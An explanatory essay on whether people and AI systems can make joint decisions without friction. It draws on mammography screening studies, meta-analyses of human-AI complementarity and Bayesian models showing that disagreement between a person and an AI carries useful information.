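# Can people and AI systems make joint decisions without friction? The case for and against seamless human-machine teaming

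## Joint decisions, friction and the argument for removing it

In human-machine teaming, people and computer systems work on a common task, each contributing part of what it needs. The task is often a decision, such as whether to call a patient back for tests or where to send a patrol. Military programmes, software companies and many researchers want the person and the AI system to make such decisions together smoothly, with the person neither hesitating over the AI's output nor struggling to use it. Critics answer that people sometimes notice the AI's mistakes because they hesitate or have to make an effort. Both sides use "friction" to mean several different things, and much of the dispute depends on which one they mean.

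### One scan, two opinions

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either finds something suspicious, they meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 screening sites that added an AI system to this routine. The software rates every scan before a radiologist opens it. It tags highly unsuspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Scans it rates as highly suspicious carry no warning, and the radiologist reads them unaided. An alert appears only if the radiologist then reports such a scan as clear. It marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider,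 and the radiologist can accept or reject it.

For each of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the software to read her scans. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the software's 2,233 alerts and rejected the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

This case illustrates most of the terms needed for the wider question. The software is an automated adviser, a system that gives a person a recommendation, score, draft or plan bearing on a decision. The reading is a joint decision because its outcome depends on both the radiologist's judgment and the AI's output. A radiologist who accepts the alert is relying on the software. Reliance means acting on the advice, whatever the person feels about the adviser, while trust is that feeling. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee of the US National Academies, adopts an older definition of trust as "the attitude that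 an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty. Trust and reliance do not always go together. A radiologist with a low opinion of the software may still accept an alert because a second look takes little effort. Rejecting the alert is an override, a decision to depart from the advice.

People can err by following wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting right advice, which is called underreliance. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. In the German study, this bias could have affected how radiologists read scans that the software tagged "normal". They spent a median of 16 seconds on those scans and 30 seconds on scans that the software had put in neither group. The difference alone is weak evidence of bias, because easy scans take less time with or without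 a tag. The tag also did not rule out further review, since 8,032 tagged examinations still went to a consensus conference and 20 of them turned out to be cancer, though the reader who raised the concern may sometimes have been working without the software.

Radiologists get much better outcome feedback, which means being told the right answer after each case, on the alerts they accept than on the ones they reject. Further tests provide the answer for a woman whom the conference recalls, but if she goes home, the radiologist learns that an override was a mistake only if a cancer shows up later, perhaps between two screening rounds.

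Augmentation means that a person with an AI does better than the person alone. In the German study, the sites found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Complementarity, which some studies call synergy, is a stricter standard because the person with the AI must do better than either the person or the AI alone. The German study could not have shown complementarity because it had no group in which the AI decided by itself.

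### Ways of sharing a decision

One way to classify joint decisions is by how much the AI does. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), a study of which tasks people would hand over to AI, used a four-step scale: full automation, AI in the lead with human help, a human in the lead with AI help, and no AI. For the question of friction, it is more useful to classify decisions by the order in which the human and AI judgments come and by what happens when they conflict. Most systems fit one of four arrangements.

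In the most familiar kind of joint decision, the AI advises and the person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Beyond AI advice* as the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside human experts. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls its two versions AI-first and human-first. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the recommendation first, then accepts or rejects it. In a human-first workflow, the person must reach a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation, which adds friction. Earlier experiments found that people in AI-first workflows decided faster and felt more confident, while human-first workflows reduced overreliance on wrong recommendations.

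Under a second arrangement, the AI decides and the person may veto, so the AI's choice stands if the person does nothing. Many people seem to want something like this for routine work. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of the help people want from AI at home and at work, 76.8% of the responses about scheduling appointments and 70.4% of those about translation included a wish for the AI to carry out the task on its own. Where more was at stake, respondents often wanted to keep the final say. One wanted an AI that would act "autonomously" but also wanted "to approve and review major changes". This combines two arrangements, since the AI needs approval for large steps but not for small ones, and somebody has to decide which steps are large. The AI can also hold the veto. The National Academies committee lists systems in which the AI limits what the person may do.

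The person and the AI can also decide separately, with a rule to combine their answers. Berger and colleagues study one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they differ, a second person breaks the tie. In ten datasets, from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, the first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases (range 22% to 49%). *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that the rule still needs 28% to 44% fewer human choices than a vote among people. The rule's main attraction is that the people involved only need to be good at the task itself and don't have to judge whether the AI's advice is any good.

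Finally, people and AI can divide the cases between them. Leibig and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a scheme in which the AI settles the scans that it confidently classes as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist, without showing its classification. In a more conservative Swedish trial of 106,000 women, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* summarises, the AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Dividing cases is the smoothest arrangement because no one else looks at the cases that the AI keeps, so no disagreement can arise over them. If the German sites had let the software settle every scan it tagged as normal, no radiologist would have found those 20 cancers.

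Real systems mix these forms. The German software partly divides the cases by tagging them, and on suspicious cases it advises only after the person has answered.

### Four meanings of friction

Workflow friction is effort, delay or interruption in getting, reading or acting on advice. For example, a radiologist might have to log in to a separate program and retype the patient's number to see the AI's result. This would take the same half minute however much the radiologist trusted the software.

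Trust friction is hesitation, checking or refusal that comes from doubt about the adviser. For example, a radiologist who has heard that the AI software does badly on images from older machines may check the marked region twice before acting, even when the result is already on the screen and easy to read. A better interface would not shorten this delay.

Disagreement means that the person and the adviser reach different answers on the same case, as when a radiologist reports a scan as clear and the software rates it as highly suspicious. Disagreement need not slow anyone down, and it can exist without anyone knowing. Eisemann and colleagues had the software rate the control group's scans too, but no radiologist saw those ratings, so any disagreements caused the radiologists no friction.

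Deliberate friction is a step that designers add so that a person thinks before accepting advice. For example, a viewer might hide the AI's mark until the radiologist has typed in a finding. In *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, La Rosa and Beretta separate this friction from "usability barriers" and describe it as a resistance in the decision itself that encourages reflection. Deliberate friction and a clumsy log-in may feel alike to the user, since both take time. But only the deliberate step is meant to make the user think, so it can be judged by whether it does.

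Seamless teaming is the ideal of joint decisions in which neither doubt about the AI nor the effort of using it slows the person down. Reducing doubt and reducing effort are separate aims, since a hospital could remove every needless click from its AI software and leave its radiologists as sceptical of the AI as before.

### Where the ideal comes from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) called for "very close coupling" between people and computers, before most of the technology it needed existed. He asked his readers to imagine directing a battle with the computers of the day. The commander states the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives a sheet of paper 20 feet long, full of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating, by which time the battle is over. Licklider had also logged his own working hours in 1957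 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking things up, plotting graphs, and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He admitted that he was the only subject, but the complaint is easy to recognise.

Licklider's complaint is about workflow friction. His views on other kinds of friction give little support to the modern ideal of seamless teaming. He wanted the computer to disagree with people by "turning up flaws in the reasoning". People would set the goals, judge the computer's contributions and take over in improbable situations for which it had no routine. He also expected the partnership to be temporary. It would last until machines outdid the human brain at most things, which might take 15 years, or "10 or 500".

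The term "seamless" entered this debate from consumer product design. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, trace a long-dominant trend towards "seamless, frictionless user experiences" in both AI and applied behavioural science, where the standard advice for changing what people do is to make it easy. Their example is Amazon's one-click purchase, which is also known to lead to impulse buying. In shopping, the designer usually knows what the customer is trying to do and can make it easier. A person who is still deciding has no settled goal, so the advice applies less well than its popularity suggests.

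Military competition made the ideal of seamless teaming urgent. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023) argues that modern militaries must embrace human-machine teaming or risk losing their edge to competitors. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) quotes the US Air Force chief of staff, who expects whichever military masters it to gain "a critical advantage". The emphasis has since moved from the machine to the team. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that armed forces should look beyond the model's reliability and seek a "cognitive fit" within the team.

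The plainest statements of the ideal are recent. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Virginia Tech, the US Army Research Laboratory and elsewhere, opens by crediting teaming with "enabling seamless collaboration between humans and intelligent systems". In marketing a product that coordinates AI agents, IBM promises design that "helps teams collaborate seamlessly" with them. IBM also warns that badly designed agents end up "either under-used or over-relied upon", and the survey lists the calibration of trust among the field's unsolved problems. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review that criticises the field for neglecting what people expect of AI, also names "seamless integration" as the aim of the human-centred alternative.

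### The National Academies and RAND

The National Academies committee, which studied human-AI teams for military command and control, favoured teaming but was wary of making it seamless. It judged that a human-AI team will outperform either member working alone only if people can understand and predict what the AI does, develop appropriate trust in it (neither too high nor too low), make accurate decisions based on its input, and control it in time. People usually take the team's advantage for granted. The committee also held that the human should in general have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons.

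Its members did not find authority alone reassuring. They cited some 30 years of research showing that people are poor at monitoring complex automation, and they expected the problem to persist with more capable AI. People also cannot serve as "independent adjudicators" of an AI's recommendations, because the quality of the recommendations directly affects the quality of the human decisions. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on a final human signature, since the advice has already partly shaped the decision by the time the person signs.

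The committee also defended the word "team" against the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who had argued that it raises false expectations and that designers should think in terms of "supertools" or "active appliances" that plainly serve a person. The committee replied that a team is defined by interdependence and coordination, that soldiers already work with animals, and that calling something a teammate does not give it equal authority. Both sides agree that the person is in command, which is the point that matters most for joint decisions.

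RAND, a US research institute, studied the practical side of human-machine teaming for Army Futures Command, which is responsible for modernising the US Army. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) notes that progress in AI does not mean the Army can put it to use "smoothly". It compares human-machine teams with the best small units, where a soldier recognises a comrade's outline and walk in the dark, and the best staffs, which absorb their commander's style over time. If that is the standard, smooth cooperation comes from long practice together, so an army cannot buy it ready-made.

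### The argument in seven premises

No single source sets out the case for seamless teaming as an argument, and few authors would defend every step. Licklider would have rejected the claim that disagreement is waste, and IBM's own warning about over-reliance is hard to reconcile with the claim that doubt is only an obstacle. The reconstruction below combines the claims needed to justify removing friction in general, each in the strongest form its supporters could give it.

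1. **A person and an AI together can decide better than either alone.** People and machines are good at different things and so tend to fail on different cases. Where that holds, each can cover some of the other's mistakes. The premise says only that such gains are possible, and the National Academies committee accepts as much: an effective team, in its account, performs beyond the level of either member.

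2. **Disagreement between them is waste.** On a yes-or-no question two conflicting answers cannot both be right, so one party's work on that case has produced an error, and settling the conflict takes more work still. In the German study the examinations that the software rated as highly suspicious took a median of 99 seconds to read, although part of that time surely went on scans that were hard in any case. The premise is most plausible where the conflict comes from a misunderstanding. Chen and colleagues recommend a shared mental model, a common picture of the task and of each member's role, partly because it reduces miscommunication. And as the AI improves, a growing share of the remaining disagreements will be the person's mistakes. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues that was already the more common kind: the AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was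 wrong in 13%.

3. **Doubt about the AI is an obstacle to be removed.** When an adviser is more accurate than the person it advises, each refusal of its advice is more likely to do harm than good. The doubt may also say more about the person's position than about the system. The National Academies committee notes that people may distrust an AI that performs well, because it acts on a wider range of information than they can see. A defender need not ask for blind faith. The claim is that designers should aim for a system that deserves trust, and then treat whatever doubt remains as a fault to correct.

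4. **Effort and interruption are obstacles too.** Attention is limited. A radiologist in a screening programme interprets hundreds of images a week, most of them showing no sign of cancer, and whatever goes into operating the software is lost to the images. Advice that is tiresome to consult will go unread, however good it is. Of the seven premises this one has the longest pedigree, since it is Licklider's complaint almost word for word.

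5. **Friction can in fact be removed.** The obstacles on Licklider's list were shared access to computers, memory, programming languages and equipment for input and output, and engineers have since dealt with all of them. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, describes the bar for starting with AI-supported screening as rather low, in principle a matter of connecting new software to existing systems. Doubt may look harder to engineer away, but defence researchers have tried. According to CSET's *Trusted Partners*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, they have concentrated on features such as transparency and reliability that "build trust into the system". CSET itself considers such features necessary and not sufficient.

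6. **The speed gained is worth having.** A decision that comes too late may be worth nothing, and in war the opponent sets the pace. In medicine the gain is capacity. Screening programmes are short of radiologists, and an hour saved on healthy women's scans is an hour for someone else's. (The Swedish saving of 44% came with a change in how many people read each scan, so it is evidence for the value of time and says little about smoother interaction.)

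7. **The person stays in charge throughout.** Almost every advocate adds this promise. IBM offers faster work "while keeping people in control". General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, told soldiers that machines should free people for ethical decisions in combat, and the Army Times reports his assurance that "we're never going to offload that on a robot". In its strongest form the premise does not require a human hand on every step. US defence policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise in advance by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. But a NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee reports, set more demanding terms for meaningful control. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, a sufficient understanding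 of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. Time and understanding are also what a person uses to check advice, so this promise is hard to keep if speed and the removal of doubt leave too little of either.

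## Whether a person and an AI decide better together than apart

The first premise is that a person and an AI together can decide better than either alone. Researchers have tested versions of this claim in hundreds of experiments. On average, people do better with the AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. How much the second result matters depends on who or what would decide if the pair didn't.

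### Two baselines

Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone, while complementarity means that it also does better than the AI alone. A pair can meet the first standard and fall well short of the second. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected earlier experiments on AI advice in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, including one in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews. People got 51% right alone and 75% right with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87% right.

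The right baseline depends on what could replace the pair. If the AI may decide by itself, complementarity is the sensible test, because there is no reason to pay for a person who makes the result less accurate. If law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is with the unaided person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept this measure, augmentation, for such cases. So if a screening programme must have a radiologist read every scan, the German comparison of radiologists with and without software is the relevant one.

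Vaccaro and colleagues also point to decisions in which a few errors do far more harm than the rest, as in radiology or bail. In these cases, it may be worth keeping a person who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents some of the most harmful errors. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it would not show this benefit against either baseline.

When the AI offers a complete answer and the person may accept or change it, simple bookkeeping shows where complementarity has to come from:

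T − A = (share of cases where the person corrects a wrong answer) − (share where the person spoils a right one)

Here T is the accuracy of the person and the AI together, and A is the accuracy of the AI alone. If the person accepts every AI answer, T equals A. In this arrangement, T can exceed A only if the person sometimes overrides the AI and the good overrides outnumber the bad ones. This is awkward for seamless teaming because the first premise is that the two together will do better than the AI alone, and that improvement depends on the person disagreeing with the AI.

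### What 106 experiments found

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of the person, the AI and the pair. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met their criteria. These described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, since many experiments had several conditions or measures.

The experiments measured performance in different units, so the team converted each result to Hedges' g:

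g = J × (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' scores spread around their average, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would put the pair about 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because g is relative to how much participants' scores vary, it cannot show whether a difference matters in practice.

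The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Making a decision | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | +0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
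| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

(In the last row both columns compare the pair with the person. The figures differ only because they come from separate statistical models. When the team analysed those 121 effect sizes on their own, both came out at 0.39.)

The average pair therefore performed better than its weaker member but worse than its stronger one. This does not refute the first premise, which is only that gains are possible. Results varied greatly, and chance accounts for very little of the variation. Among the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 favoured the pair over both of its members. Such complementarity was common in these experiments, but a designer should not have expected it by default.

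Few experiments studied creating content, such as text or pictures, so the estimate for it is uncertain, though its difference from the estimate for decision-making is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work the person can supply the idea while an AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each answered the same question in full, and the person then chose.

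Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. In one, a model classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's and left the rest to people. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, and accuracy rose to 93%, from 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse ones (5.5 out of 7) than people who wrote their own (5.8). Three experiments are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two successes suggest that dividing the work is worth trying.

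### Fake hotel reviews and birds

The most informative way to divide the results is by whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair usually did better than either one alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) includes two tasks that show this contrast clearly because they had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

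On the first task, participants had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. The AI got 73% right, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. On the second, they had to identify birds in photographs. The AI again got 73% right, but people alone got 81% and people with the AI 90%.

If people could not tell when the AI was wrong and followed it on a random share of cases, their accuracy would be a weighted average of the AI's and their own. For the hotel reviews, following the AI 78% of the time would give 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55, or about 69%, which is what the pair achieved. Participants may not have behaved this way, but they did no better than if they had. For the birds, no such average can exceed 81%, so people who reached 90% must have taken the AI's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

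Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer and when to trust the AI's. The hotel figure is consistent with this. At 55% accuracy, people did barely better than a coin toss, so they had little to check the AI's advice against. By contrast, someone who knows what a woodpecker looks like can see when the AI has mislabelled one.

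Knowing how the AI performs can help people, as can knowing the task. Cabrera and colleagues showed some participants descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could raise the pair's accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. The second effect supports the advocates of seamless teaming, since some of the doubt it removed was misplaced, but the first effect added doubt where people had too little.

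### Whether explanations help

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people judge when to trust an AI, because people would reject an answer if the reasons for it made no sense. Early studies seemed to confirm this, since people did better when the AI explained its answers. But when Bansal and colleagues reviewed those studies, they found that the AI alone had outperformed the person and AI together in every one, so people might have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often.

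Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Across three tasks, 1,626 people judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone learned the right answer after each case. On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%. On the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also did better than either people or the AI alone.

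Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. With the most influential words highlighted, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%. People became more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when it was right cancelled the losses when it was wrong. Even explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy.

The wider evidence up to 2023 is consistent with this. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. Language models can write far more fluent explanations than the highlighted words of 2020, but this has not obviously solved the problem. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), GPT-4 models helped 95 people judge whether tutors had praised students correctly. People working with the AI did better than people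 alone but worse than the AI alone. Written explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also took extra time and had no significant effect on performance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) also reports no significant change in accuracy or reliance when a language model wrote an analysis to go with each recommendation.

### Outcome feedback

The poor average result may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found little that would let participants learn how good the AI was. A typical participant attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback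 in any condition.

The re-analysis compared results with and without feedback, again measuring the pair against the better of the two. Without feedback, the estimated g was −0.17, with a 95% credible interval of −0.37 to 0.00. (If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval.) With feedback, the estimate was +0.12, with an interval of −0.28 to 0.34. The estimated difference was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). The higher estimate with feedback is encouraging, but the data are compatible with no difference.

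The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI explained its answers. Results were clearly negative when explanations came without feedback, at −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, the estimate was positive, at +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), though it was based on only 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether to trust the AI.

Berger and colleagues also stress that this evidence is correlational. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback come from the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, which used an AI chosen to match human accuracy, and that itself favours complementarity. When Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the original meta-analysis's moderators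 added in turn, the direction of the effect did not change. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out that other differences contributed to the effect.

Experiments by Bansal and colleagues also complicate the finding on explanations. All their participants received feedback and some also saw explanations, but the explanations brought no improvement. Feedback may make explanations less harmful without making them useful. An experiment that randomly varied both feedback and explanations could show whether this is true.

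If feedback does help, the laboratory results understate what a person and an AI can achieve after practicing together. The results may still describe many workplaces quite well. For example, the conditions in an experiment without feedback are fairly similar to those in which the German radiologists rejected alerts.

### Whether participants could have known better

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, raise a more basic objection. Researchers can't say that people decided badly without knowing what deciding well would have been. Hullman and colleagues propose testing whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information in the experiment. That participant would need to know the possible outcomes, the available choices, how the researchers will score each choice, and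 enough about how the advice relates to the truth to work out how likely each outcome is.

One example is an experiment on booking flights with an AI that predicts delays. Booking a flight that leaves on time earns $0.50, and booking a delayed one costs $1. Declining costs $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is delayed. If p is the probability of a delay, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5p on average and declining is worth −0.5 + 1.3p, so booking is better when p is below about 36%.

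Now suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, both for flights that will be delayed and for flights that will not, and it predicts a delay. If 10% of all flights are delayed, the chance that this one will be is only 31%, because most of the warnings come from the much larger number of punctual flights. The participant should ignore the AI and book. If 30% of flights are delayed, the chance is 63%, and the participant should follow the AI. A participant who knows the AI's accuracy but not how often flights are late cannot tell whether to follow it, so researchers cannot fairly say that this person relied on the AI too much or too little.

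Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best choice in at least one condition.

This criticism weakens some conclusions more than others. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can still show that people were more accurate with an AI than without it. By the same reasoning, a finding that a pair scored below the AI still holds. But the criticism undermines the usual explanation for such a finding, that people are biased or irrational in how they use advice. Some of them may have been making sensible guesses about things nobody had told them. Employers could often fix that cheaply by telling staff how common the problem is and how often the AI misses it.

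### Current language models

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis classified or predicted rather than writing text. In October 2026 the same team published an update restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI beat people working alone by an effect size of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The team's checks on the agents' work were small, but errors would have to be large and one-sided to produce this pattern.

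The second figure rests on fewer experiments than the first, because only 54 of the 451 measured the AI alone. Most research on working with language models therefore still cannot show whether the person improved on the AI. The update also links explanations to greater augmentation, which seems to contradict the earlier findings. Both could be true if explanations make people agree with the AI more. Agreeing with an AI that is usually right raises a weaker person's score, which counts as augmentation even if the person gets no better at judging when the AI is wrong.

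In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents, reasoning and deception. The majority vote of people working alone was right on 49.9% of questions, and the AI was right on 68.9%. A rule that chose between their separate answers according to how confident each was got 69.3%. The rule had little room to improve on the AI's score because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

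Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the AI had the lowest confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, but that margin means little on fewer than 200 questions. People gained 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right and showed no significant gain where it was wrong, so they had become better at agreeing with the AI but not at catching its errors.

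Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks that were hard for the AI, such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by other AI systems, which gave people more room to contribute. Groups of three people got 62.5% right by vote and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. People's mistakes also overlapped less with an AI's than Sonnet's did with those of Google's Gemini, so on these tasks a person was a more useful second opinion than another AI.

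Almost none of this potential turned into accuracy. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, and even the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Helping people directly did not work reliably either. When people saw several candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. It rose on the questions Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. Shi and colleagues treat this as a comparison between conditions, not proof that the assistance caused the drop. If it did, help that makes agreement easier can stop people from correcting the AI's mistakes, which is the reason to involve them.

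Pairings of people and current models do sometimes succeed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with help from a conventional planning algorithm, a language model or both. The full combination scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 of the better alternative, which paired the algorithm with either the person or the language model. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of people and AI agents averaged 88 points on a creative search task, compared with 73 for groups that mixed two different language models. This is a gain over AI alone, and it fits the earlier hint that such combinations suit creative tasks better than decisions.

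The general pattern has therefore held as the technology changed, but the size of the effect in any one study is a poor predictor of the effect with a new system. Published experiments also test older models than those now in use. Participants in both 2026 question-answering studies came from an online recruitment service, so specialists might catch more of the AI's errors. But in *AI Knows Best?*, experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions and lost much of the benefit.

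Human-AI pairs have done worst on tasks where the AI alone outperforms the person alone, and more accurate AI increases the number of such tasks. Xu and colleagues left one set of short factual questions out of their combined tests because GPT-5-mini had almost no room to improve. It answered 177 of 180 correctly, while people answered 147 correctly. Even with perfect judgment about when to step in, people could have corrected at most three of its answers, and they were wrong on at least 30 that it had right.

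## Disagreement as information

Advice that never changes what a person chooses does not improve the choice. A radiologist who would recall the same women with or without the software gets no benefit from it, however accurate it is. This counts against the second premise of the argument for seamless teaming, that disagreement between a person and an AI is waste.

The same is true when someone averages a person's and an AI's numerical predictions. If the person values a house at $300,000 and the AI values it at $340,000, a weighted average may be closer to the true price than either figure. If both value it at $300,000, every weighted average is also $300,000. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves that when the two predictions are the same in every case, no weighting of them can produce complementarity.

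### What advice adds to what a person knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure how much an AI could help a particular person. They start from loss, a number for how badly a decision turned out. The value of some information, v, is the amount by which it could cut the average loss of someone who used it perfectly, compared with someone who had no information and made the same choice in every case. If H is what the human knows and A is what the AI reports, then

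v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

In words, the AI's value to this person is the value of having both sources minus the value of what the person already knew.

Suppose that half of 100 patients have a disease, so giving everyone the same diagnosis would be right 50 times. A doctor gets 80 right, an AI gets 85 right, and someone who combined their information perfectly would get 90 right. The AI alone gets 35 more right than giving everyone the same diagnosis, but its information can add at most 10 to the doctor's 80. Making the AI more accurate may not raise that limit. If it improves from 85 to 88 by getting better at reading signs that she already reads well, the combined figure may stay at 90.

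Amin and colleagues show that v(A|H), the value the AI adds to the human's judgment, is close to zero when the AI summarises the same X-ray an expert has just read, but can be many times the AI's value on its own when a disease is rare. In their example, one patient in 1,000 has the disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, using separate evidence. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because most flags come from the many healthy patients. After two flags, it is 83.1%. If a doctor should treat only when disease is more likely than not, treatment would require both flags.

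In this example the AI helps by agreeing with the doctor, but its agreement is informative only because it could easily have disagreed. If the patient had been healthy, the AI would have raised no flag 99 times out of 100. An AI tuned to agree with the doctor would flag whatever she flagged, so its flag would leave the chance of disease at 6.5%.

### Two opinions that agree and are wrong

Agreement can also mislead when the two opinions rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose that a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 1. The doctor notices a sign that triples the odds, and the AI detects a different sign that also triples them. Both have seen a test result that divides the odds by 4. (Each piece of evidence is independent of the others, once one knows whether the patient is sick.)

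- The doctor's odds are 3 ÷ 4, or 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%.
- The AI's odds are the same, so it also arrives at 43%.
- All the evidence together gives 3 × 3 ÷ 4, or 9 to 4, which is 69%.

A doctor and an AI might agree that a patient is probably healthy when each has noticed a sign of illness that the other missed, and the two signs together suggest that the patient is ill. Because their conclusions match, they would need to discuss their evidence to find the mistake.

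If the doctor treats the AI's 43% as an independent opinion, she multiplies her odds of 3/4 by the AI's 3/4 and gets 9/16, or 36%. Her estimate falls when it should have risen to 69%, because she has counted the bad test result twice. She can correct this without seeing the AI's other evidence if she knows which evidence they share. Multiplying 9/16 by 4 removes the second count of the test result and gives the correct odds of 9/4, or 69%.

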